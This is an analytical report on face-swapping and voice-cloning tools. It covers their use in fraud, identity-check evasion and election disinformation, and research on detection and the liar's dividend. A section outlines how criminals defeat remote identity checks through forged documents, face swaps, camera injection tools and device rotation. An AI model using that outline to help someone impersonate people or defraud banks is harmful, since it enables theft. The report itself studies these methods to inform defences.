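Zhang and colleagues compared UniSwap with five programs that replace a person on video, each paired with a separate voice converter. UniSwap scored best on an automatic test of lip synchronisation. Thirty people also rated UniSwap and four of the pairings out of 5. UniSwap scored 4.11 for lip synchronisation, against 3.67 for the best pairing, but came last for likeness to the donor's voice, with 3.87 against 3.98 to 4.08 for the others. The comparison didn't include ordinary face swappers, which keep the original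 mouth movements. Voice conversion usually keeps the original timing, so a face swap and a converted voice may already match fairly well, and a joint model could bring less benefit.

UniSwap is also too slow for a live call. On an H100, a data-centre graphics card, it generates 13.6 frames a second, so a one-minute video takes about 110 seconds. It works on blocks of 24 frames, just under a second of video, so even a faster chip would leave a delay of about a second. For now it makes recorded clips easier to fake, because one program does a job that used to need two.

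A joint model could also help a witness. UniSwap replaces the whole person, so it could hide the hair, build and clothes that a face swap leaves visible. But the model sets facial expressions from the audio, so the clerk's glances at the door might disappear. It also handles only one speaker at a time. Zhang and colleagues measured likeness to the donor and didn't test whether anyone could still identify the original person.

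### How much masking research gives impersonators

Masking research has borrowed far more from face swapping and voice cloning than it has contributed to them. In three masking studies, the copying ability came first. Muştu and Ekenel mostly used existing face swappers as masks, Muletta and colleagues used a voice-cloning model, and *Reverse Personalization* runs a copying method backwards.

Some impersonation tools borrow masking techniques. To train UniSwap, Zhang and colleagues needed pairs of videos with the same movements and words but different people. They made these pairs by masking real clips, replacing each speaker with a moving stick figure and converting the voice to a random speaker's. They then trained the model to restore the original. FAMS and StreamingSwap also learn by undoing an alteration. However, UniSwap's training used crude masks and a standard voice converter, so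 it didn't need better masking tools.

A developer of masking tools can therefore argue that publishing them gives impersonators little they don't already have. Someone who wants to look like the deputy minister on a call would do better with InSwapper than with FAMS, which matches donors less often and takes 200 steps to generate a picture. Shchekotov and colleagues make a similar argument for face swapping in general, saying that convincing tools are already public and that people who build detectors need training examples at least as good as the attackers' fakes.

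One reply is that a tool can make impersonation easier even if it was already possible. FAMS produced much better-looking pictures than InSwapper. ALADDIN swaps a face in 0.29 seconds on an H100, while APPLE, a diffusion model of similar quality, takes 5.8 seconds. ALADDIN would therefore take about five minutes to make 1,000 pictures, and APPLE more than an hour and a half. Shchekotov and colleagues accept that this lowers the cost of abuse at scale.

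Better image quality also removes clues that viewers use to spot fakes. *Adaptive Identity Anchoring* (2026) proposes a way to improve the training data of video face swappers, and says this would remove the over-smoothed skin that often gives a fake away.

Another reply is that a hospital, a newsroom or an app store might refuse a "deepfake" program but accept the same software as a privacy tool. More people would then install it and learn to use it, and more programmers would maintain it. This is plausible, but none of these papers measures it. Evidence would have to come from investigations that identify the software offenders used.

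The argument that publication adds little is convincing for tools such as DeepPrivacy2 and for studies that test existing swappers as masks. It is weaker for a new general-purpose swapper for which privacy is only one of the stated uses. ALADDIN and UniSwap are more useful to impersonators than any of the masking tools described here, and neither was designed for masking.

### What developers say about misuse

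Hukkelås and Lindseth, whose tool accepts no donor face, still say that generating realistic people could help someone produce deepfakes, and they point to research on detection and watermarks. In the FAMS paper, Kung and colleagues warn that scammers might use synthetic identities, and they call for watermarks, detectors, laws and public education. Their warning is about invented faces, although their model can also copy a real person's face.

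Developers of swapping tools tend to ask for consent and labels. *Adaptive Identity Anchoring* would require consent from everyone whose face goes into the training data, and Zhang and colleagues say that anyone deploying UniSwap should require consent and control access. Luo and colleagues say that faster streaming may increase the risks, and they recommend getting permission. They also report taking demonstration clips from the video site Bilibili and finding donor pictures through Google Images, but they don't mention asking the people shown.

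Shchekotov and colleagues go further than a statement by publishing a detector for images made by ALADDIN and giving the trained model only to approved researchers. The detector doesn't work as a general deepfake detector. They also published the program's code, and the main stage of training took about 4.5 hours on four H100 GPUs, so restricting the model may delay a skilled team only briefly.

### Designs that block copying

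*Disguise without Disruption* (2023), a paper on masking faces while keeping them useful for analysis, argues that masking shouldn't rely on real identities because that would compromise both the donor and the person being masked. A tool that accepts only invented donors follows this rule, but how well it prevents impersonation depends on where in the tool that restriction is enforced.

If the limit is a separate step that runs before an ordinary face swapper, anyone with the code can remove it. Frick and colleagues make the same point about protections in open-source deepfake tools generally. The limit works better on a company's or hospital's own server, where users can upload a video but can't change the program. An employee there couldn't use the masking service to put a colleague's face on a patient's video.

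Leaving out the donor input altogether is stronger, because an attacker would have to train or build another generator to impersonate someone with the tool. This stops a masking service from becoming a source of fakes, but it does little to reduce their total number, because the attacker could download InSwapper instead.

A service that lets users supply their own donors could instead compare each one with a list of known faces and refuse matches. Ma and colleagues wanted an invented face to be far from everyone else's in their database, and the same comparison could block a real person's photo. But the check would also refuse harmless invented faces by mistake. If the recogniser wrongly matches strangers with probability p, and the list has N people, the chance of a wrongful refusal is roughly:

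1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a thousand, a list of 100 politicians would block about 10% of invented faces, and a list of 1,000 would block about 63%. A stricter threshold that lowered p to one in a million would reduce the 63% to 0.1%, but it would let through more faces that look like someone on the list. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is only approximately true.

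Such a list could protect the deputy minister, whose photos are public. To protect the clerk, or anyone else whose face the service doesn't hold, the service would also have to check that the donor had agreed.

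## Fraud with copied and invented faces and voices

Fraudsters change their faces and voices either to impersonate a particular real person or only to hide, in which case any pleasant, believable stranger's face or voice will do. The schemes differ mainly in the donor, the source of the new face or voice.

| Donor | Why the victim cooperates | What the fake has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone the victim knows or answers to, such as a boss, relative or minister | Trust or obedience | Resemble one person, sometimes in conversation |
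| A celebrity | Faith in a famous name | Resemble one person in a clip that nobody can question |
| An invented person | Affection, or belief in a stranger's story | Look real and hide the criminal |

A fraudster who copies a boss or a celebrity is impersonating them, while one who hides behind an invented person is masking, the same operation that protects the ministry clerk. Romance scams can rely on masking because the victim would send nothing if he could see who was on the call.

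### Bosses, ministers and relatives

In January 2024 a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video conference with what looked like the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues. Fortune (2024) reported that he put aside his initial suspicions and sent the fraudsters $25.6 million (HK$200 million) in 15 transfers. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) quoted a police officer as saying that everyone else on the call was an impersonation.

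The police think the criminals recorded the video beforehand rather than swapping faces live. In *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator from June 2024, Hong Kong's security secretary said the criminals had probably built the conference from public clips of the executive. The worker had no real exchange with anyone in the meeting. The fake officer gave his instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment details by instant message. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* reports that Arup told the Financial Times that "fake voices and images were used". None of these accounts identifies the software, so the fake video could have come from face swapping, lip-syncing or facial reenactment.

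In May 2024, a trading company employee spent nearly 30 minutes in a similar video conference with a fake finance chief, who told the employee to transfer almost HK$4 million. The police believe the suspect again played altered public videos. A boss can give orders with little interaction, and a junior employee may not expect any.

In early 2025 fraudsters phoned some of Italy's richest business people in the name of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto. They asked for money to free Italian journalists supposedly kidnapped in the Middle East, and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay it. The targets included Giorgio Armani and the chairman of Pirelli, according to a Financial Times article in the AI Incident Database's *Italian tycoons targeted by fake defence minister in alleged AI fraud* (2025). The callers first posed as the minister's staff, in several rounds of calls that seemed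 to come from the staff's own numbers. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, paid nearly €1 million. Investigators later found the money in a Dutch bank account and blocked it, according to ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case*.

It is less clear how the criminals produced the voice. Crosetto said they used AI to simulate it. A ministry official told the Financial Times that the voice "was played back", which suggests a recording. StratNews Global, drawing on Reuters, reports that the callers passed the phone to a man they presented as Crosetto, who then asked for money. If he answered questions, live voice conversion or a good mimic would explain the call better than a recording.

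The voice may also have mattered less than the story. About a decade earlier, when convincing voice cloning was much harder to get, a man posing as the French defence minister asked more than 150 prominent people for money, supposedly in part to free hostages in Syria. His gang raised $85 million, far more than investigators have traced to the Crosetto calls.

The largest recent case is also Italian. In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, a private bank in the Intesa Sanpaolo group, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive. The message was a request for a series of urgent transfers through Fideuram's treasury so that Intesa wouldn't miss a deal abroad, according to Avico's *Truffa da 36 milioni all'ex presidente di Fideuram* (2026). The criminals supported the request with emails and a cloned voice, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla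 banca Fideuram* (2026). The voice imitated a well-known business lawyer, and about €95 million left the bank, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026).

The bank recovered part of the money, but at least €36 million, which the criminals had converted into cryptocurrency, was still missing in September, according to Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026). Avico credits the newspaper Corriere della Sera with the story, so the reports may all rest on one investigation. They agree that the criminals cloned a voice but disagree on whether the chairman heard a recording or held a conversation. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) adds that criminals used the same method to steal €24 million and €2 million from two other banks, and that prosecutors are investigating one suspect.

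Some impersonators try to get into people's accounts before they try to get money. In May 2025 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned that criminals were posing as senior American officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages, often sent to other officials and their contacts. Once they had the recipient's trust, they tried to get into personal accounts, for example by sending a link to another messaging service. Voice messages are the easiest format for a fake because the recipient can't interrupt them. In December 2025 the FBI warned again that the campaign was continuing.

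Scammers who target families usually invent an emergency. A caller sounds like a grandchild who has been in an accident or is under arrest, and needs money at once. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to these "distress" scams in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The voice may not have to be very close, because a frightened grandparent on a poor phone line is much easier to fool than speaker-recognition software.

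### Celebrities

Fakes of celebrities are usually aimed at many strangers at once. The FBI describes "investment clubs" that use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives to promote fraudulent opportunities on social media or in video calls. Fraudsters can copy hours of public footage of famous people, and viewers don't expect a celebrity in an advertisement to answer questions. Lip-syncing may therefore work as well as face swapping, since a fraudster can take a real interview and replace only the words.

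Few figures isolate the money lost to such clips. The Hong Kong police found or received reports of 21 deepfake videos of officials and celebrities between November 2023 and May 2024, and had the platforms remove all of them. The police had no report of anyone losing money as a direct result. This is weak evidence that the videos did no harm, because a victim who saw an advertisement, joined a chat group and lost their savings weeks later might blame the chat group. But it shows that the number of fake clips is a poor guide to losses.

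### Invented people

In October 2024 Hong Kong police announced the arrest of 27 people in a ring that had allegedly taken about $46 million from men across Asia. According to the police, its members used AI-generated photographs to pose online as attractive women and steered the men towards fake cryptocurrency investments. When a victim asked for a video call, they used deepfake software to appear as the woman in the pictures. This is the clearest use of live face swapping among the cases described here, but the $46 million covers the whole scheme, and it is not known how much of it depended on the calls.

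An invented donor face is easier for the criminal to use than a copy of a boss's face, because it has to match only the pictures he sent earlier. It also gets around some of the safeguards that work against impersonation. A masking service that refuses photos of real people would still supply the fake girlfriend's face, and there is no real woman whose consent a tool could ask for or whom the victim could call to check.

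The scammer behind a swapped face may have been forced to take part. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams to organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run them. A program that reveals the original face may therefore identify a trafficking victim.

Job applicants have also used disguises. The FBI reports online interviews in which the applicant's lips don't match the sound, or a cough is audible while the face stays still. It treats these as signs of "voice spoofing" or possibly voice deepfakes, which leaves open whether the applicants converted their voices or had someone else speak for them. Companies and individuals reported losing almost $13 million to employment scams involving AI in 2025. The FBI thinks the interview schemes usually aim to gain access to a company's computer network, so the damage may not take the form of money paid to a fraudster.

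### Getting past a remote identity check

The legal duty to identify customers is called "know your customer", or KYC. Banks and other businesses let people open accounts from home by photographing an identity document and then their own face. Software compares the two faces, and a liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, for example by asking the customer to blink or turn their head.

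In *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), the World Economic Forum sets out how criminals attack this process:

1. They steal, buy or forge an identity document, or generate one with AI.
2. They swap the face on the document onto a person or a video.
3. They feed the result to the bank with a camera injection tool, software that replaces the picture from the phone's or computer's camera with a video of the criminal's choosing.
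4. They change devices and internet addresses between applications, so that the bank doesn't connect them.

Comparing faces is the weakest barrier. The bank's software computes the same kind of similarity score that face swappers learn to raise, and a swap made with InSwapper can score higher than a genuine photo. The comparison is even less useful when the document is invented, because the same criminal supplied both the face on the card and the face on the screen. The bank then has to rely on the liveness check and on checking the document with its issuer.

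The Forum examined 17 face-swapping tools that people discussed on criminal forums, Telegram and social media. Five offered live swapping, and three of those could send the result to a virtual camera, which other programs treat as a real one. Six preserved fine facial expressions. Most of the tools were for entertainment, and none could clone a voice by itself. The researchers relied on the tools' documentation and websites and did not test the tools, so these counts reflect the features developers advertise.

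They also studied eight camera injection tools. Three were free, and the others cost between about $10 and $3,000. Only three could stream live video, and most responded too late when a check required a random movement. Some got past checks that run in a web browser, but they generally failed against verification apps that test whether anyone has tampered with the device. The Forum concludes that even mediocre face swaps can deceive certain systems under some conditions, and expects the tools to improve.

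The Forum's main technical advice is to check where the video comes from as well as what it shows. An app can look for virtual cameras and for camera changes during a session. It can also prompt the user to move in unpredictable ways, or flash the screen in different colours, which a swapped face has to reflect correctly and without delay. A doubtful result should lead to a further document check or human review. The Forum doesn't measure how many attacks each check would stop. A check that rejects awkward lighting will also reject honest customers in dark rooms.

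Hong Kong police broke up a gang that stole people's identities and used a face-swapping program to apply for online loans between September 2022 and July 2023. The loans totalled HK$200,000, about a thousandth of the Arup loss. Police arrested nine people in August 2023 and described the case as the first they had solved involving AI face swapping.

By the end of May 2024, the police had recorded three deepfake frauds since they began counting them separately in 2023: the loan gang, the Arup call and the fake finance chief of May 2024. The legislator whose question prompted the government's reply had cited a study that found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city in early 2024. A growth rate means little if the starting number is tiny or unpublished. The police count can understate the problem because it leaves out victims who never noticed the deepfake or never reported it.

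### What the FBI's figures cover

In 2025, the FBI began counting complaints that mention AI, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. It received 22,364 of them that year, with losses of $893 million. The FBI counted $20.877 billion in losses across all internet crime.

AI-related share = 893 million / 20,877 million = 4.3%

The closest category to the Arup and Fideuram cases is business email compromise, in which someone poses as an executive or supplier, usually by email, and gets a company to pay the wrong account. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $30 million of its $3 billion in losses, or about 1%.

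| Crime type | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | All losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
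| Impersonating government | 260 | $7.1 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
| All internet crime | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

These shares could be too low for several reasons. The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related only when it refers to AI, and a victim who believed a cloned voice may never learn that software produced it. The FBI's breakdown by crime type also covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints, so some appear only in the last row. Many victims also never file a complaint. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans actually lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, including $6.3 billion through AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

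The federation's $6.3 billion estimate for AI fraud is 7.1 times the FBI's figure, and its estimate of total losses is also 7.1 times the FBI's. The federation appears to have multiplied both FBI figures by the same factor, which would leave AI's share at 4.3%. An estimate made this way can't show whether victims of AI fraud are more or less likely to report it than other victims.

The $893 million, however, covers much more than face swapping and voice conversion. The FBI includes fraudsters who use chatbots to write emails, invent dating profiles or keep up thousands of conversations at once. Its definition requires only a reference to AI, so it could even cover a victim who invested in a fake AI company. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses, and the FBI describes both chatbots and fake celebrity videos in that category without separating their losses. It publishes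 no figure for altered faces or voices.

The FBI argues that the gap between AI-related and total investment losses shows how many victims don't realise that AI was involved. That may be right, but the same gap would appear if most investment scammers didn't need AI. To separate the two explanations, investigators would need to examine the messages, calls and videos in a sample of complaints.

A single case can also greatly change these totals. Arup's $25.6 million loss is almost as much as Americans reported losing to all AI-related business email compromise in 2025. If the victim of one such call didn't recognise it as a fake, the FBI's total could be little more than half the true figure. But the low share fits the small number of confirmed cases, and suggests that most criminals still find ordinary emails good enough.

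### Call-backs, second approvers and delays

The Hong Kong police advise people to test a caller by asking them to turn their head and answer questions. Either test would probably have exposed the Arup recording, which couldn't respond. Live face swapping weakens the head-turning test because the fake face follows the caller's head. Procedures that don't rely on an employee judging a face or voice are safer, because they work however good the fake is.

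In a call-back, the employee ends the conversation and, before paying, contacts the supposed sender using a number from the company's own records. A number given in the message is unreliable, and so is caller ID, since the calls in the Crosetto fraud seemed to come from the ministry. Crosetto learned of the fraud when a businessman who had already paid contacted him. If they had spoken a day earlier, the businessman would not have lost the money.

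A second approver helps only if he or she checks independently. Suppose, for illustration, that a fake call would deceive one employee in ten. If two employees check separately, the chance that both approve the payment is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%

If the second approver only asks the first whether the finance chief confirmed it, the chance stays close to 10%. Putting both on the same call doesn't help either, because they would see the same fake colleagues. The second approver should ring the finance chief. At Fideuram, the criminals deceived the chairman, so the rule has to apply to the most senior people too.

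Delays give everyone time to make these checks, and they counter the urgency and secrecy that all these stories share. They also leave more time to recover the money. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze stolen funds in 3,900 cases, involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. Victims had reported these cases quickly enough for a freeze to be worth trying, so the share frozen across all fraud must be far lower.

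One of the FBI's examples comes close to a test of the call-back. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudster's account. The receiving bank had frozen that account the month before, over a different theft, and asked the city's bank to confirm that the payment instructions were valid. They weren't, and the city's bank recalled the money without anyone having to work out how the criminals had deceived the city.

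Warnings from outsiders can also help victims who have nobody to call back. In an operation against cryptocurrency scams, the FBI contacted 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them didn't know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million. One woman was about to sell her house to invest $500,000.

This evidence is encouraging but thin, consisting of individual rescues and an agency's estimate of its own success. A proper test would compare fraud losses at companies that require call-backs with losses at similar companies that don't, or losses before and after a bank introduced a delay. Companies still have good reason to require call-backs without such a test, because a phone call takes little effort and the Arup worker made 15 transfers without a call that reached the real finance chief. Tools for tracing the original speaker, such as TRIDENT, can help the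 police only after the fraud, and by then the money may be in cryptocurrency.

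## Disinformation, and doubt about genuine recordings

Disinformation is false material that people spread on purpose. A company can stop a fraudulent payment by calling the person who supposedly ordered it, but voters who hear a politician's voice on the phone, or see her face in a video, rarely have anyone to call. One recording can reach thousands of people, its makers can spend days polishing it, and nobody can interrupt it with a question. The makers may want people to believe something false, or may be satisfied if people no longer know what to believe. Either result is much harder to measure than stolen money.

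### Fakes before three elections

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The message told people not to vote and, according to NHPR (2024), included the Biden catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey". Steve Kramer, a political consultant working for the campaign of Biden's rival Dean Phillips, had arranged the calls, which seemed to come from the phone number of a former Democratic official in the state. Starks (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks*, said that Kramer had needed only an acquaintance's help, publicly available software and $150.

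The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, fined Kramer $6 million. According to CyberScoop, it charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls with a false number, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. None of these accounts shows how many people did not vote because of the call.

A more elaborate fake appeared three days before the Irish presidential election of October 2025, when a Facebook account called RTÉ News AI posted what looked like a bulletin from RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster. In it, an AI copy of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. A fake Connolly confirmed this, and a copy of RTÉ's political correspondent, Paul Cunningham, said that the election was cancelled and that Connolly's opponent, Heather Humphreys, would win automatically.

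The video stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours and got almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares, according to The Irish Times (2025). Ireland has more than 3 million registered voters, so even if every view came from a different voter, fewer than 1% of them saw it there. Copies also circulated on X, which labelled them as manipulated media but left them up.

Experts thought the video was unusually good. Its makers had mixed genuine and generated footage and accurately copied RTÉ's set and graphics, according to RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake*. Barry Scannell, a member of the Irish government's advisory council on AI, found it convincing enough to look for the story on RTÉ's website and other news sites. He then saw from the Facebook page that it was made with AI.

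The Electoral Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) confirms that its staff asked the platforms to remove the video. Platforms rarely acted on reports of disinformation during the campaign, according to the Irish Examiner's *Social media firms seldom acted on reports of disinformation*.

Connolly won in a landslide, but her win is a weak test of the video's effect. A poll published the week before had put her on 38% and Humphreys on 20%, and a candidate 18 points ahead can lose many votes and still win.

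It is hard to tell whether a fake recording contributed to a candidate's defeat. Shortly before Slovakia's general election in September 2023, fake audio clips circulated in which the party leader Michal Šimečka seemed to talk about rigging the vote and raising the price of beer. Šimečka lost, and some people suspected that the clips had turned voters against him. To test this, researchers would have had to compare voters who heard the clips with similar voters who didn't.

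The technique is missing from all of these accounts. The Biden recording could have come from voice conversion, with someone reading the script, or from text-to-speech cloning. The difference hardly matters to someone who receives a short message with no live exchange.

### Forecasts and counts

Warnings about deepfakes have preceded several American elections. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) describes a gap between the warnings before that vote and what actually happened, and calls the public cases of the previous two years isolated or even anecdotal. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts expected 2024 to be the "first AI election", with a flood of deepfakes and invented evidence of fraud. The New Hampshire call came early that year. Isabel Linzer, an elections specialist at the Centre for Democracy and Technology,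 told RTÉ in 2025 that the US election had nevertheless avoided any major AI incident, but she warned against concluding that the danger had passed.

By the 2026 midterms, AI-generated material had become a normal part of American campaigning. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 ads that used it, most without telling voters. These ads came from candidates and political groups, whereas earlier forecasts had mostly concerned anonymous fakes and foreign governments. The count covers any AI-generated material, so it doesn't show how many ads made a real person appear to say something they hadn't said.

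NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 32 false claims about the midterms by 26 October. They had appeared 432 times across 12 platforms, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). NewsGuard doesn't say that all the claims were AI-generated. In the Irish campaign, researchers found mostly low-quality AI content and one "highly convincing" deepfake, the Connolly video, according to RTÉ.

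These counts suggest that the forecasts were wrong about the number of convincing secret fakes. They can't show how much harm the few convincing ones did, and they probably miss fakes in phone calls and private messages.

### Recognising a fake

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, asked people to compare real voices with AI copies. Participants thought the copy and the original were the same person in about four comparisons out of five. They recognised AI-generated voices as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

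Listeners may be better at detecting clones of voices they know. The participants in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* had never heard the speakers, and the paper suggests that the same clones might not convince a speaker's partner or close friend. A president's voice probably falls in between, since voters know it well but only from broadcasts.

Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* that people could tell real faces from generated ones, and real voices from generated ones, more often than chance. Skill with faces didn't carry over to voices, so somebody who is good at spotting swapped faces may not notice a cloned voice.

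Asking a chatbot whether something is AI-generated doesn't help much either. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports tests by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't identify AI-generated images, sound or video, even those they had made themselves.

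### How much a fake persuades

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested how viewers respond when told that a video is fake. In two of their three experiments, participants watched a one-minute clip of an invented local official, John Carter, apparently admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The researchers had filmed one actor and swapped in another actor's face with a face-swapping program. Some participants saw the unaltered version, and a control group saw one in which slot machine noise hid the confession. The third experiment used a fully generated video of an invented vegan influencer confessing to eating meat.

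Some participants first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. The table shows the share who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, swapped face | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, genuine | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
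| Influencer, generated | 87.5% | – | 56.0% |
| Influencer, genuine | 83.3% | – | 78.9% |

In the control group, 10.4% judged the official guilty on the basis of the video. Without a warning, viewers believed the swapped face almost as often as the real one. They also did not rate the swapped version as more likely to be a deepfake. On a scale from −3 (definitely not a deepfake) to 3 (definitely a deepfake), they rated it 0.27 on average and the genuine one 0.33.

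Around half of the people who accepted the warning and knew the video was fake still relied on it to judge the person guilty. This may overstate the effect outside a laboratory. The characters were fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that participants may have judged Carter as they would a film character, whose crimes are real within the story. The groups were also small, with 34 to 60 people each.

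It is unclear whether deepfakes persuade better than older methods. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of experiments, describes two studies in which people found false messages more vivid and credible as deepfakes than as text or text with photos. Other researchers have found no such advantage over text.

*Beyond Credibility* reports an experiment with 802 people that compared three ways of attributing the same false message to a politician: a deepfake, a crude edit and a real clip presented in a false context. Viewers found neither the deepfake nor the crude edit very credible, yet both left them with a false belief. Only the deepfake also damaged their view of the politician. An ordinary editing program may therefore be enough to mislead people about a fact, while a realistic fake may do more harm to a reputation.

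### Dismissing a genuine recording

Realistic fakes also help people who want to deny something they really said or did. The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend". The Brennan Center describes a case, reported in July 2023, in which an Indian politician insisted that embarrassing recordings of him were AI-generated, but research teams agreed that at least one was authentic.

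People can also doubt a genuine recording without anyone lying about it. In January 2019 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after several months out of public view. Soldiers who thought the video was fake attempted a coup, and the president later confirmed that the video was real.

Such a denial doesn't always succeed. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol, who blamed AI for a recording of himself and a colleague. Replies to his post showed less trust and more uncertainty than replies to a post that contained an actual deepfake. One person told him that he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake his voice.

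For *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real scandal, or watched video of it, in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented response in which the politician claimed that the story was false or the video a deepfake. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in another the politician blamed political opponents.

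Both versions of the denial raised support for the politician when the report was written. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. Claiming the report was fake also won more support than apologising. When the report was a video, denials raised support in only one of four comparisons. The denials did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

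Schiff and colleagues collected these answers between February 2021 and November 2022, when convincing fake video was much rarer. Grohmann, Halle and Appel repeated the test in early 2024 (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026), using genuine clips of two American politicians who slurred their words during speeches. They told 182 people, mostly German students, that the politician was allegedly drunk. Half then read a false claim that the clip was a deepfake, and half read an apology. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.4 and 4.1 out of 7, while those who read the apology rated both at 3.0.

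This looks like a large dividend even against video, but the experiment had no group that saw no response. An apology for being drunk at work may lower a politician's rating, which would make any denial look good by comparison. The researchers' own analysis points the same way. The total difference was 1.22 points, and only 0.20 of it came through the belief that the video was fake:

0.20 / 1.22 = 0.16

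About five-sixths of the gap therefore had some other cause. The apology is an obvious possibility, though participants may also have admired a politician who fought back.

Platforms can cause the same doubt by labelling a genuine video as fake. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a false warning cut the share who believed Carter's genuine confession from 90% to 66%. A general reminder that deepfakes exist also weakened belief in the confession, but didn't make viewers more likely to call the video a fake. The researchers therefore advise against general warnings.

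### A witness nobody can see

The clerk who saw the envelopes of cash faces a harder version of this problem. Suppose the broadcaster gives her an invented face and a converted voice, and explains the disguise in a caption. Because viewers cannot recognise her, no colleague can confirm that she works at the ministry, and no neighbour could expose her if she were an actress.

The politicians in the liar's dividend experiments had to lie about a recording, but the deputy minister can truthfully say that the broadcaster admits in the caption that the face is artificial. He can then ask why anyone should believe the rest. The clerk's most direct answer would be to show her face, but she can't safely do that.

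Suppose a political rival wants to ruin an honest deputy minister. He films an actress reading a script about envelopes, gives her an invented face and voice, and copies the broadcaster's caption. The caption accounts for the unnaturally smooth skin, the missing name and the absence of any trace of the woman online, which might otherwise have made viewers suspicious. A deepfake detector would correctly report an altered face in both his video and the broadcaster's, so it couldn't help viewers decide which witness to believe.

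If the two videos look alike, a viewer's confidence has to come from the publisher's record:

chance that the witness is genuine = honest masked interviews / all masked interviews it shows

For illustration, if two of every 100 masked witnesses shown by a careful broadcaster are fabricated, a viewer can be 98% confident that the witness in one of its videos is real. If 70 of every 100 on an anonymous channel are fabricated, a viewer who sees the same video there can be only 30% confident.

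Blurred faces and silhouettes create the same difficulty, since a dishonest producer could always put an actor behind a screen. A swapped face adds expression, and the makers of *Welcome to Chechnya* found that viewers respond strongly to it. That helps an honest witness hold an audience, but it helps an actor posing as one just as much, so an expressive face is not evidence that a story is true.

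In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) tested how a fabricated witness affected 1,250 people in Britain. Everyone read about a fictional hit-and-run crash on which a local politician had only commented. Four of the five groups then watched an AI-generated woman say on a podcast that she had seen him at the wheel. These groups rated him as more likely to be guilty than the group that saw no video. A warning that the clip was probably a deepfake, and so probably false, reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Participants also believed the woman more when she had an Indian accent than when she had a British one. The researchers suggest that flaws in a generated voice may be harder to hear in a less familiar accent.

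Given this result, people may still listen to the clerk when they know her face is false, but they may also believe the actress. None of these experiments tested the caption the clerk needs, which would say that her face is false but her words are true. Researchers could test it by showing the same interview with her real face, with a swapped face and the caption, and with her face blurred.

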